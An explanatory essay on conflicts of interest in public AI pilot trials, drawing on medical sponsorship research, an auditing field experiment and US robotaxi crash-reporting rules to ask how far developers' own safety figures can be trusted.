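# Conflicts of interest in who runs and reports public AI pilot trials

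## What is a conflict of interest in an AI pilot, and who has one?

A pilot is a limited use of a new system on members of the public, which helps somebody decide whether to use it more widely. Many AI systems reach the public this way. Waymo, an American robotaxi company, started carrying passengers without a human driver in a few places and then expanded. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, gave half of its clinicians AI Consult, a tool that checks their work. New York City launched MyCity, a chatbot for business owners, in 2023. The British government ran two public pilots of its chatbot, GOV.UK Chat, before opening it to users of the government's app in May 2026.

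All of these organisations stood to gain if the trial went well, and most of them also produced the main evidence on how it went. This arrangement is common and usually legal, and there are decent reasons for it. Readers still have to decide how far to believe a safety figure from somebody who wanted it to be good. Medicine has dealt with this problem for much longer than the AI industry, and the usual vocabulary comes from there.

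### The definition from medicine

The political theorist Dennis Thompson wrote the standard definition of a conflict of interest in 1993. *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Biomedical Research* (Spevick, 2003) quotes it as a set of conditions in which professional judgment about a primary interest, such as a patient's welfare, "tends to be unduly influenced" by a secondary one, such as financial gain. The Institute of Medicine, a US advisory body, adopted a similar definition in 2009, in the National Academies chapter *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, which refers to circumstances that create a risk of undue influence. This small change is useful because a critic only has to point to the circumstances, without showing that anyone's judgment is actually biased.

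The primary interest is the main duty, which for doctors and medical researchers includes patients' welfare and honest research. *Conflict of interest in Health Technology Assessment decisions*, a paper on how French authorities decide which treatments to reimburse, adds "the duties of public office", which extends the definition to cases like a government chatbot. In an AI pilot, the primary interest is the safety of the people who use the system or meet it on the street, and a truthful account of what happened to them. The secondary interest is whatever else the same party wants from the trial, such as revenue or promotion. Most secondary interests are legitimate, but they become a problem when they have too much influence on a decision about the main duty.

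A conflict of interest exists whether or not it changed anything. The National Academies call it a judgment about the situation, not the person. They also address people's tendency to defend themselves by pointing to their motives or their results. Outsiders can rarely establish motives, and a serious attempt would be intrusive. Most people affected by a decision cannot check the results, and experts who can may only manage it after the damage is done. Checking results is often harder in AI pilots than in medicine, since the company may be the only party with the raw logs.

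Conflicts also come in degrees. The National Academies judge how likely undue influence is by asking how much the secondary interest is worth, how long and close the relationship is, and how much discretion the person has. They judge how serious the harm could be by the importance of the primary interest, the number of people affected and how accountable the decision-maker is to others. Applied to AI pilots, these questions can give a slightly surprising ranking. A robotaxi company has a lot of money at stake, and people can die in crashes. But the Standing General Order, a US federal order in force since 2021, removes some of the discretion of named companies by making them report certain crashes of automated vehicles. A civil service team testing its own chatbot doesn't stand to profit from the result, but it can have wide discretion if it writes the marking scheme, marks the answers and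 publishes the marks itself.

A conflict of interest is different from a conflict between two duties, which the National Academies would call a conflict of obligation. A robotaxi company faces a conflict of obligation if it keeps a crash video private to protect an injured passenger. Keeping the video private to protect a funding round is a conflict of interest. Outsiders can find it very hard to tell the two apart.

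### Who does what in a pilot

An AI pilot can involve seven roles. The developer builds the system and the operator runs it during the pilot. The host is the clinic, city or agency where the pilot takes place, and the funder pays for it. The evaluator analyses the data and writes the results, the publisher releases them, and the regulator decides whether the pilot may start or continue.

The table shows who held each job in three cases. The robotaxi column draws on Waymo's *Safety Impact* web page and *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2023). The clinic column describes the first large study of AI Consult, reported in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025). The chatbot column relies mostly on *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (Government Digital Service, 2026), a blog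 post by the team that built the chatbot.

| Role | Robotaxi service (Waymo) | Clinic trial (AI Consult, 2025) | Government chatbot (GOV.UK Chat) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Waymo | Penda Health and its records-software vendor, on an OpenAI model | Government Digital Service, on an Anthropic model |
| Operator | Waymo | Penda Health | Government Digital Service |
| Host | Cities such as Phoenix and San Francisco | Penda Health | Government Digital Service, through the GOV.UK website and app |
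| Funder | Waymo and its investors | OpenAI, for the study | UK government |
| Evaluator | Waymo | Staff of Penda Health and OpenAI, with one author from Nairobi County | Government Digital Service |
| Publisher | Waymo, on its website and in journals | Penda Health and OpenAI | Government Digital Service and ministers |
| Regulator | US road safety regulator and state agencies | Kenyan health authorities, Nairobi County and an ethics committee | UK data protection regulator, for personal data |

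Waymo fills five of the seven rows, and everyone listed as an author on the crash comparison by Kusano and colleagues works there. The Government Digital Service also fills five, and the government it belongs to provides the funding. OpenAI had several roles in the Kenyan study. It made the underlying model, paid for the study, took part in the analysis and selected the 108 physicians who rated the clinicians' work. Those physicians did not know which visits had involved the tool, which does help protect against biased ratings. Nairobi County approved the research and also supplied an author.

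Outside organisations that help with a pilot can also have a stake in it. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament, Baroness Lloyd (2026) said that GOV.UK Chat undergoes "independent evaluation" and that the team had worked on its safeguards with the AI Security Institute and Anthropic. The institute is a government body, and Anthropic sells the model that GOV.UK Chat uses.

These jobs can be separated further than this. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial of AI Consult in the same clinic network. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial, PATH, a global health organisation, sponsored it, and six family physicians registered in Kenya judged the outcomes. OpenAI gave Penda Health computing credits and technical advice but had no part in the design, the analysis or the decision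 to publish. Even so, the paper discloses that two of its authors hold stock options in Penda.

### Stakes other than money

Governments do not sell their chatbots and ministers make no money from them, but anyone in government who has praised a chatbot in public has an obvious reason to hope that its accuracy figures hold up. In *Mayor Adams Releases First-of-Its-Kind Plan* (2023), the New York City Mayor's Office press release that launched the MyCity chatbot, the small business commissioner called the website that housed it "a game-changer for small businesses" when the pilot had only just begun. In Britain, the government made GOV.UK Chat one of the Prime Minister's "AI Exemplars" in July 2025, according to the Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK has entered the chat* (2025), with a further public pilot still to come that October. When the tool reached the app, the Technology Secretary,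 Liz Kendall, promised "clear, reliable information" in the press release *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support* (2026).

Most formal conflict-of-interest policies cover only money. The National Academies defend this on practical grounds, arguing that money is no more corrupting than ambition but is easier to measure and therefore to regulate. *Understanding "interests"* (2025), a historical paper, draws on Adam Smith, Jeremy Bentham and Max Weber to argue that definitions should explicitly name non-financial interests. The opposing worry is that if ambition and curiosity count, everybody has a conflict about everything and the term stops being useful.

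The wider definition seems better for AI pilots, because under a money-only rule there would be nothing to declare in most government trials. A workable limit is to count only stakes in the particular result, where the person or organisation would be noticeably better or worse off if the pilot came out badly.

A clinic that built its own tool clearly has a conflict of interest, because people who have put a lot of work into a tool want it to succeed, whether or not they hold stock options. Penda's staff spent many rounds designing AI Consult, and Penda's own quality team carried out the safety audit of the first version.

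Insurers also have a stake, though much of it favours accurate numbers. An insurer that underestimates a robotaxi's crash rate will lose money on claims, but one that overestimates it can profit if customers will pay the premium. In 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that US car insurers fund, asked the road safety regulator to require standardised reporting of the miles that automated vehicles drive, which would make companies' claims easier to check. But Waymo's page also quotes the institute's chief research officer praising the company's transparency, under the heading "Waymo Safety Research Partners".

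A rival company's interest is less clear. It may gain customers if a competitor's pilot fails, but a bad enough crash can turn the public against every robotaxi, including its own. The body that permits a pilot can also want it to succeed. Utah set aside certain rules so that a company called Doctronic could try AI prescription renewals, and officials who create such an exemption presumably want it to go well.

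### Why the interested party runs the pilot anyway

Most AI systems could not be trialled if everyone with a stake in the result were kept out, because the company has the system, the data and the engineers, and is usually the one willing to pay.

When the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) first released crash reports under the Standing General Order, it warned that it had not adjusted the counts for miles driven. Manufacturers held the mileage data and did not report it to the agency, so anyone who wanted to calculate a crash rate had to get the mileage from the companies.

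Expertise is most useful in a pilot when something goes wrong. In the first weeks of the AI Consult rollout, Penda staff who sat in with clinicians noticed that the advice arrived too late to be useful, because the software slowed down when many clinicians used it at once. Penda rewrote the code, and Korom and colleagues report that responses then took less than three seconds on average. An outside evaluator could have recorded the problem but probably couldn't have fixed it.

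Medicine sometimes allows people with a conflict of interest to help run a trial. The National Academies give the example of a scientist who holds the patent on a discovery and helps design its first clinical trial. The trial may need that scientist to make sure that doctors use the product safely, but the Academies say such cases should be exceptional.

This argument is a much stronger reason for a company to run a pilot than to evaluate it. Hardly anyone outside Waymo can run a Waymo car, but plenty of people can calculate its crash rate if they have the crash and mileage counts and someone to explain the logs.

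### Where a stake can affect the results

Waymo says on its own page that comparing crash rates takes just four numbers, the crashes and miles for automated cars and the same for human drivers, but that "many decisions about the study design" can affect the answer. The National Academies make much the same point about clinical trials, where the lead investigator has wide discretion over matters such as who may enter the trial and whether the treatment caused a patient to get worse.

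In AI pilots, these decisions are mainly about defining incidents, measuring exposure, choosing outcomes and releasing results. For example, suppose a pharmacy chain tests a chatbot in two towns, Northam and Southam, to answer customers' questions about their medicines.

The chain has to decide what counts as an incident. It could count every answer that a pharmacist would have corrected, or only those that customers complained about. Counting complaints will give a much lower number, partly because customers who get a confident wrong answer often don't realize it is wrong. A party with a stake in the result may still choose a strict definition. The Government Digital Service rates a GOV.UK Chat answer as accurate only if it meets all the standards of published guidance, so an answer that covers only part of a question can fail.

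Exposure is the amount of use that incidents are measured against, such as miles driven, patients seen or questions answered. Suppose the chain records 12 incidents in 6,000 chatbot conversations in Northam and 6 incidents in 1,000 conversations in Southam. Southam has fewer incidents, but its rate is three times as high, at 6 per thousand conversations compared with Northam's 2. The Southam manager could make Southam look safer, without hiding an incident or lying, by reporting incidents per message. If each Southam conversation contained five messages, the rate would be 1.2 per thousand messages, which looks better than Northam's 2 to anyone who misses the change of unit.

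Control over exposure data matters even when an outsider does the analysis. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), a paper on pricing insurance for automated vehicles, uses Waymo's published mileage as its exposure base. Waymo reported 170.7 million driverless miles through December 2025 and passed 200 million in February 2026. These numbers may well be right, but any error in them would carry over into the paper's calculations.

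**Choosing outcomes.** Suppose pharmacists read a sample of the chatbot's answers and rate 95% of them clear and complete. That rating is a process measure, which describes how well the chatbot did its work. It doesn't measure whether anyone took the wrong dose. Good answers probably lead to fewer wrong doses, but customers may ignore them, or the few bad answers may be dangerous.

Process measures can be justified scientifically because serious harm is rare, and a trial may need an enormous number of people to detect a difference in it. For AI Consult, Agweyu and colleagues cite simulations in which a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in rare events such as hospitalisation and death. But process measures also tend to be the ones a developer can improve most directly, which gives a party with a stake in the result a self-interested reason to prefer them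 as well.

Whoever **releases the results** decides when to publish, how much to include, and what goes in the headline. The pharmacy chain could report both towns, or report only Northam and describe Southam as a technical test. An organisation can also publish results at the same time as it announces the decision they are supposed to inform. In March 2026, the Government Digital Service published its findings from the two GOV.UK Chat pilots in a blog post that also announced the chatbot would go to all users of the app. The findings may justify that decision, but outside critics had no chance to examine them before the team announced it.

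## Does a stake in the result change what gets reported?

Most of the evidence on this comes from medicine. Drug companies have paid for trials of their own products for decades, and most published trials name their funder, so researchers can sort the trials by who paid and compare the results.

The main summary is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a review for Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical evidence. It combined 75 papers that each compared company-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies funded in other ways. Those papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, an overview of research on industry influence.

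Lundh and colleagues found that company-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independently funded ones to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If 50 in every 100 independently funded studies found that a product worked, about 64 in every 100 sponsored studies would. Lundh and colleagues rated the evidence on results as moderate quality and the evidence on conclusions as low quality.

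The review is much less useful on harms, which are the main thing to measure in safety pilots. Only four papers compared them, and the risk ratio of 1.37 had an interval from 0.64 to 2.93, which is compatible with sponsors reporting harms either more or less favourably than everyone else.

Reviewers normally judge a trial with a checklist that asks whether the researchers assigned patients at random, whether anyone could foresee the assignments, whether patients and doctors knew who was getting which treatment (blinding), how many patients dropped out, and whether the researchers left out outcomes they had planned to report. Lundh and colleagues found no difference between sponsored and other studies on most of these items, and the sponsored studies did better on blinding. Companies seem to run technically sound trials that still favour them more often, and Lundh and colleagues conclude that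 the standard checklists cannot explain this. A reader who finds nothing wrong in a company's methods section has therefore not ruled out bias.

### Do sponsors just back winners?

If companies mostly test products that already look promising, their trials will come out better even if nobody's judgment is biased. A late-stage drug trial costs $35 million on average, and a company would be foolish to spend that on a product it expected to fail.

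The economist Tamar Oostrom tested whether a funder's stake affects reported results in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (2024). She looked at trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics, where different funders have often compared exactly the same drugs. For example, Wyeth funded 14 trials comparing its antidepressant Effexor with Prozac, a rival's drug, and Effexor did better in 12 of them. Effexor did better in only one of the three trials that had other funding.

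Across the whole data set, a drug appeared 49% more effective when its manufacturer was involved in the trial than when the same drug faced the same competitors without that involvement. Sponsorship also raised a drug's chance of being the most effective in its trial by 28 percentage points, from a base of 39%. The quality of the drug can't explain this, because it is the same drug in both groups. Oostrom got similar results after allowing for how long each drug had been on the market, which suggests the gap isn't due to lucky early trials followed by more typical results. The gap was larger among company-funded trials alone, where rival sponsors wanted opposite results.

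The innocent explanation is partly right, because Oostrom also found that companies do test more effective drugs. A simple comparison of sponsored and unsponsored trials therefore combines the effect of that choice with the effect of bias. The study covers only psychiatric drugs, and Kush Dhody, president of a contract research company, warned in Drug Discovery News' *Sponsorship effect* that the findings may not apply to other conditions. Psychiatric trials mostly measure symptoms on rating scales, which may leave more room for judgment than a count of deaths or crashes.

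The COMFIT project covers a wider range of medicine. In *Association Between Commercial Funding and Estimated Intervention Effects in Randomized Trials*, Nejstgaard, Clayton and colleagues compared trials that other researchers had already grouped because they asked similar questions. In preliminary results presented in 2022, from the largest of their 17 source studies, the ratio of odds ratios was 0.90 (0.84 to 0.96), meaning that commercially funded trials gave estimates about 10% more favourable to the treatment. The effect is modest, but the interval excludes 1, which would mean no difference. Their full database had 4,936 trials, of which 35% did not report who funded them.

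### How a result can be tilted

A product looks better next to a weak rival, and Oostrom found that drug companies pick worse comparison drugs for their trials. The study's main estimate of how sponsorship affects results excludes this effect by holding the comparison fixed, so an ordinary sponsored trial could have both biases. AI developers can also choose what to compare their products with. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* (2025) covers 131 studies of commercial AI products that analyse images of the eye, and only 10 tested two or more products against each other. Another 29 compared a product with human performance and had no other reference standard, so they could not show which was right when the human and the AI disagreed.

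**Choice of outcome** is harder to attribute to sponsors. *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons* covers 192 trials that compared a statin, a type of cholesterol drug, with another drug. All but three reported only surrogate outcomes, which are measurements that stand in for what patients care about, such as a cholesterol level instead of a heart attack. Using a process measure in an AI pilot is a similar choice. But because almost every statin trial used surrogate outcomes, whoever funded it, that choice can't explain a difference between funders.

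Individual cases can be worse than the averages. *Comparing the clinical trial characteristics of industry funded trials* gives the example of GlaxoSmithKline's marketing of the antidepressant Paxil for adolescents. Researchers who later re-examined the raw data from a trial first reported in 2001 found that Paxil was no better than a placebo on any of the efficacy outcomes the trial had specified in advance, and that the company had played down serious harms.

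**Timing of the analysis.** The same paper mentions concerns that companies stop trials early for financial reasons, but good evidence on how often this happens is hard to find. It is easier to show that repeatedly checking the results raises the risk of a false positive. Suppose a treatment does nothing, and researchers will declare success if the result passes the usual 5% threshold. They will be wrong one time in 20 if they check once, at the end, but about one time in seven if they check five times at even intervals and can stop whenever the result passes. Careful researchers fix the dates in advance or use a stricter threshold for early checks. The operator of a robotaxi service or a chatbot can check its own figures every day, and readers usually can't tell why a report covers the months it does.

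Non-publication explains most of the sponsorship effect that Oostrom found. Trials were more likely to be published when they favored the sponsor's drug, and this link was weaker for drugs without a company sponsor. The effect shrank a lot once Oostrom added unpublished trials to the data. Oostrom found no sign that sponsors had biased the design through trial length, dose or choice of patients, although they could have done so in ways the data didn't record.

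When some results go unpublished, every published trial can be accurate while the collection as a whole misleads. In 2005 leading medical journals began to refuse trials that had not been registered before they started, and Oostrom found a smaller sponsorship effect after that date. Registration may not explain all of the difference, because other transparency rules and social norms were changing at the same time. But it does let outsiders notice that a result is missing. If a company quietly drops an AI pilot that it never registered, outsiders may not know there was a result to ask for.

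The **wording of conclusions** matters because many people read little else. Lundh and colleagues found that sponsored studies were less likely than other studies to have conclusions that matched their results (risk ratio 0.83, 0.70 to 0.98). If 90 in every 100 independent studies had conclusions that matched their results, about 75 in every 100 sponsored studies would. Only six papers had looked at this.

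Who writes the paper may also matter. Among the 409 industry-sponsored trials in *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, about 91% of those with a company-affiliated author favoured the sponsor's product, compared with 79% of those without one. This is weaker evidence than Oostrom's, since companies may assign their own staff to the most promising products, and favourable results are probably cited more often. Still, the Waymo crash comparison and the first AI Consult study also had company authors.

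### The evidence from trials of AI

There is little evidence specific to AI. Several recent reviews tally who funded medical AI studies, but there doesn't seem to be a study that sorts AI trials by funder and compares their results, as Lundh and colleagues did for drugs and devices.

The counts vary by field. Only 50 of the 131 studies of eye-imaging products (38%) were independent of the manufacturer. Researchers with ties to the manufacturer co-wrote 80 of the other 81, while manufacturers directly funded only 14, so a reader who checked the funding statements but not the authors' affiliations would have missed most of the involvement. Seven of the 36 products on sale had no published peer-reviewed evidence.

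*Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care* (2026) covers 31 randomised trials, of which academic institutions funded 14, industry seven and a mixture of sources five. *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care* (2026), which covers tools that advise family doctors and similar clinicians, found only 11 studies, five of them funded by industry. Academic funding doesn't guarantee independence, because university researchers often test tools they built themselves.

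These numbers are too small to settle much. Suppose 60% of the academic heart trials had favourable results, and the 12 trials with industry or mixed funding were 1.27 times as likely to have them, the ratio Lundh and colleagues found. Those 12 trials would then have about two more favourable results than they would at the academic rate, a difference that chance could easily produce.

The case that a stake tilts AI results rests mostly on analogy with drugs. The analogy seems reasonable for medical AI, since Lundh and colleagues found no difference between drugs and devices in how strongly sponsorship was linked to favourable conclusions (though only four papers had compared them). It is looser for robotaxis and government chatbots, because those pilots usually have fewer rules on registration and reporting than drug trials, which leaves more room for selective reporting. But a robotaxi crash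 happens on a public street, so the company can't easily hide it.

### Does it help to declare the stake?

The usual remedy is for the author to declare the conflict of interest so that readers can allow for it. Experiments suggest that people aren't very good at allowing for a declared conflict, and that declaring one can even lead advisers to give worse advice.

In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) had 147 students take part in an experiment on guessing the value of jars of coins. Some were "estimators", who saw each jar briefly from a distance and earned more for accurate guesses. The rest were "advisers", who could examine the jar closely and then suggest a value to an estimator. Some advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate. The others had a conflict of interest because they earned more when the estimator guessed high. The experimenters told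 only some of the estimators about this conflict.

The jars were worth $18.16 on average. Advisers with no conflict suggested $16.48, and those with an undisclosed conflict suggested $20.16. Advisers whose conflict was disclosed to the estimators suggested $24.16. Disclosure therefore raised the advice by $4, but the warned estimators discounted it by less than an extra $2.50. They guessed less accurately and earned less money than estimators who had received no warning.

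Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers may feel freer to exaggerate once they have warned the other person, which psychologists call moral licensing. Advisers may also exaggerate on purpose, to offset how much they expect the other person to discount their advice. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) examined both mechanisms in further experiments. A later direct replication of their main 2011 study, which used house prices, again found that advisers gave more biased advice when they had to disclose. It found little or no effect on how recipients responded, but when its results were combined with the original's, recipients did lose money from disclosure.

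In other experiments, disclosure reduced bias. Koch and Schmidt found this when advisers could build a reputation and the people they advised got feedback, and Church and Kuang found it when recipients could punish bad advice. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that these experiments made it unrealistically easy to catch a liar. The advisers knew the true value to within a narrow range, so anyone who went outside it was plainly lying. A doctor who prefers a sponsor's drug can usually give a respectable reason, and may well believe it. The article defends Cain's own earlier work and declares no conflicts of interest, which is correct if only financial interests count.

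The reply is fairly convincing for medicine, but AI pilots involve both claims that outsiders can check and judgment calls. If a company says there were no crashes on a certain date, anyone with a police report of one can show that the claim is false. But many decisions in a pilot are judgment calls, such as whether a chatbot's answer was "mostly right", and a biased person can make all of them in good faith.

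None of these experiments exactly matches a published trial report, which many people can read and check in their own time. Expert readers don't respond consistently either. Oostrom cites some evidence that doctors trust trials less when drug companies fund them. But Maderer (2019), in a Carnegie Mellon University news article, describes a study in which disclosures didn't change journal reviewers' recommendations or their ratings of a paper's methods, conclusions and objectivity. Readers can learn from a disclosure that a conflict exists, but not how much to discount the result.

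### Changing who pays the checker

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a field experiment that tested a stronger remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat. The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator, which required heavily polluting factories to have their emissions audited every year. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, as AI companies do when they hire outside auditors.

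The rules already barred auditors from working for the same factory for more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its licence for filing false reports. Even so, the regulator, the auditors and the factories all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, often less than the measurements would have cost, so some auditors were presumably making numbers up.

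The experiment covered 473 factories in and around Ahmedabad and Surat over two years, 2009 and 2010. The researchers put about half of them, chosen at random, under a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
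- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the repeat readings earned more.

The researchers also sent engineers to some of the factories under the old system and found the ordinary audits unreliable. Auditors reported that 7% of factories were over the legal limit for suspended particles, a common air pollutant, while the engineers found that 59% were. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers'. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit.

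The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. Firms that audited factories under both systems at the same time reported higher pollution at the factories where the central fund paid them, so it's unlikely that the new system had simply attracted more honest auditors. The new system didn't end false reporting, though, and an implausible number of particle readings were still just under the limit.

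About six months after the last audits, average emissions at factories under the new system were 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest factories, which faced the harshest penalties if the regulator learned their true emissions. The share of readings within the legal limit barely rose. Part of the gap comes from a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group. Capping the most extreme readings reduces the gap to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

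This is probably the best evidence that a stake in the result changes what a checker reports, because the researchers changed the incentives themselves and measured actual pollution separately. They can't say which of the four parts caused the improvement. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the parts depend on one another. For instance, auditors might have kept the higher pay without reporting more accurately if nothing else had changed, and repeat visits would do less if factories could still choose a lenient auditor.

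Duflo and colleagues estimated that the system cost about $1,300 per factory and brought benefits of about $7,300, but warned that these figures rest on strong assumptions. They also noted that two years may be too short to see whether the engineers would eventually start colluding with the auditors. 3ie, which helped fund the study, reported that the regulator was changing its rules to make audits independent.

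Copying this in an AI pilot would be harder in one respect, because someone checking a robotaxi crash or a chatbot's answer usually depends on the operator's logs, whereas an engineer can return to a factory ten days later and measure the same chimney.

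## What counts as an incident, and who decides?

In the US, NHTSA, rather than the robotaxi companies, defines what counts as an incident through its Standing General Order, and California has added further rules. Government chatbots have nothing comparable, so driving is the best example of how much a definition can include or leave out.

### What the Standing General Order makes companies report

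The current version is NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025). It applies only to companies the agency has named. There were 106 of them in May 2026, according to NHTSA's notice *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026). The order covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving in at least some conditions, and "Level 2" driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a human driver stays responsible.

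A robotaxi company can decide whether to report an event by going through four questions:

1. Was there a crash? This means a physical impact with another road user or with property that causes, or allegedly causes, any damage, injury or death. A robotaxi can be involved without touching anything, for example if it brakes in a way that makes two other cars collide.
2. Did it happen on a road in the US that the public can use?
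3. Was the driving system on? It counts as on if it was running at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended.
4. How bad was it? The company has five days to report a crash if somebody died or went to hospital, an airbag went off, a vehicle needed towing, or a vehicle hit a "vulnerable road user" such as a pedestrian or cyclist. Other crashes go into a monthly report if the company expects the damage to exceed $1,000. Below $1,000, a crash still counts if the robotaxi was the only vehicle involved or if it hit another vehicle or an object.

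The 30-second rule means that a company can't leave out a crash just because the system switched off shortly before the impact. In October 2021, for example, a test car run by Pony.ai crashed in California within 2.5 seconds of its driving system shutting down, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing for legislators. NHTSA also defends the 30 seconds by arguing that handing control to a human takes time and that people can be confused about who is driving.

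A complaint, lawsuit or news story alleging a crash is enough for the deadline to start running, even if the company hasn't confirmed the crash. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the agency's guide to the data, explains that a company must pass on new information it receives but doesn't have to look for more.

Suppose a robotaxi is waiting at a red light and the car behind rolls into it, causing $600 of damage. The company doesn't report this. If the robotaxi rolls into the car in front and does the same damage, the company reports it the following month. If an ambulance takes a passenger to hospital after either crash, the company has five days to report it. But if a passenger in the first crash has a sore neck and sees a family doctor the next day, the company still doesn't have to report the crash.

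### What changed in June 2025

The third amendment took effect on June 16, 2025. The table shows the main differences from the previous version, which NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* sets out.

| | Before | Since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Death, trip to hospital, or harm to a vulnerable road user | Report within one day, update within ten | Report within five days, update only if certain facts change |
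| Minor crash of an automated driving system | Report every crash | Report only above $1,000, or if the vehicle crashed alone or hit something |
| Vehicle towed after a crash with Level 2 driver assistance | Report within five days | Report only if the crash meets another test |
| Month with nothing to report | Confirm this to NHTSA | No report |
| Several companies connected to one crash | Each reports it | One reports it, unless another has different information |

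Some of these changes are hard to object to. The one-day deadline forced companies to keep staff on call over weekends and holidays, while NHTSA often didn't follow up for several days. Most companies also contacted the agency directly about the worst crashes. Multiple reports of the same crash sometimes only caused confusion.

The damage threshold is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to use the data as a safety record, because a company's crash count could fall after June 2025 without any change in how its cars drive. NHTSA kept the 30-second rule partly because changing it would make new reports hard to compare with old ones. This is a good reason, but the damage threshold also makes new and old reports hard to compare.

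Ending the monthly confirmations also means that when a company files nothing, an outsider can't tell whether it had no crashes to report or failed to report one.

### California gave up its stricter rule

Under *Section 227.48* of the California Code of Regulations, a company testing automated vehicles used to have 10 days to report any collision that damaged property or hurt or killed somebody. The rule set no minimum for damage and applied no matter who hit whom, so the $600 bump at the red light would have counted.

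This rule applied only to test vehicles, so the state required less information about a car once it was in commercial service. Companies with a "deployment permit", which they need to charge passengers, did not have to send the state any crash reports. According to the California State Assembly briefing, they sent crash data anyway. They also had to report to NHTSA.

On April 28, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) announced new rules in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Companies must now send the state the same crash reports they send NHTSA, for commercial cars as well as test cars. The DMV's *Express Terms* (2026), a January draft of the testing rules, replaces the wording that covered crashes with any damage with the federal criteria. So California now gets crash reports on commercial robotaxis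 but no longer gets reports of the minor crashes that the federal order leaves out.

California did keep some independence. If the federal government scraps its order, companies will still have to report to the state under the order's June 2025 version. The California DMV's rules for commercial service also require companies to report when they had no collisions and to report their miles every quarter, neither of which NHTSA's order requires.

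### The case for narrower and wider reporting

The main group speaking for the industry is the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a trade group whose members made about 99% of the cars and light trucks sold in the US, according to its letter to NHTSA (2021). In its 2026 comments, the group asked for five business days instead of five calendar days to report serious crashes. It and others also questioned the agency's estimates of how much work the reports take.

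The general argument for narrower reporting is that reports take time and that many trivial ones can make the important ones harder to notice. NHTSA accepts much of this. After reading thousands of reports, the agency concluded that "fender benders" are less likely than other crashes to provide information it can act on.

The argument about cost looks weak for robotaxis. NHTSA estimates two hours per report and about 11,100 hours a year for all reports on automated driving systems, which is the work of five or six full-time employees across the whole US industry. The estimate also assumes 5,425 crashes a year, while the California State Assembly briefing counts 927 in the 12 months before June 2026. Even if each report takes several times as long as estimated, reporting costs far less than running a fleet of robotaxis.

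The worry about burying important reports is more reasonable, since the agency has limited staff. But nobody can recover crashes that companies never reported, and anyone who finds minor crashes distracting can filter them out of a complete file.

Consumer Reports, a US consumer organisation that tests cars, took the opposing side in the 2026 consultation. NHTSA lists it among the groups that raised concerns about the order's definitions of "crash" and "notice", and among those that raised issues with the public data, such as how much companies can withhold and whether anyone can verify it. Various commenters also asked for data on near misses and fleet mileage, and for independent checks.

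The agency turned all of this down. It describes the order as an early warning of possible defects, not a tool for comparing companies, and argues that checking reports first would delay them. It can ask for mileage when it investigates a particular company. This fairly describes what the agency needs, but the public also needs to know whether robotaxis are safe, and these reports are the main record companies have to produce.

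Rear-end collisions show why minor crashes matter. They made up 58% of the automated-vehicle crashes reported to California between 2018 and 2022, according to a study that the California State Assembly briefing cites. The driver behind is often to blame, but the automated car may be at fault too. NHTSA investigated Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, over complaints that its cars braked hard for no good reason and that other drivers ran into them. The agency closed the case in August 2024, after a recall to fix the software.

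If Cruise's cars were on the road today, bumps of that kind would go unreported whenever the damage was under $1,000 and nobody was badly hurt. NHTSA acknowledges that an automated car can contribute to a crash while standing still, and relies on more serious crashes, customer complaints and press reports to reveal a pattern. That may work, since even a small bump can do $1,000 of damage to a modern car, but a pattern would still be easier to notice in a full set of reports.

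### What happens when nothing hits anything

On December 20, 2025, a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic signals, and Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or longer 1,593 times. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved and spent 53 minutes on hold during one call, according to the California State Assembly briefing. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo's chief executive. The federal order required Waymo to report these stops only if they led to a crash.

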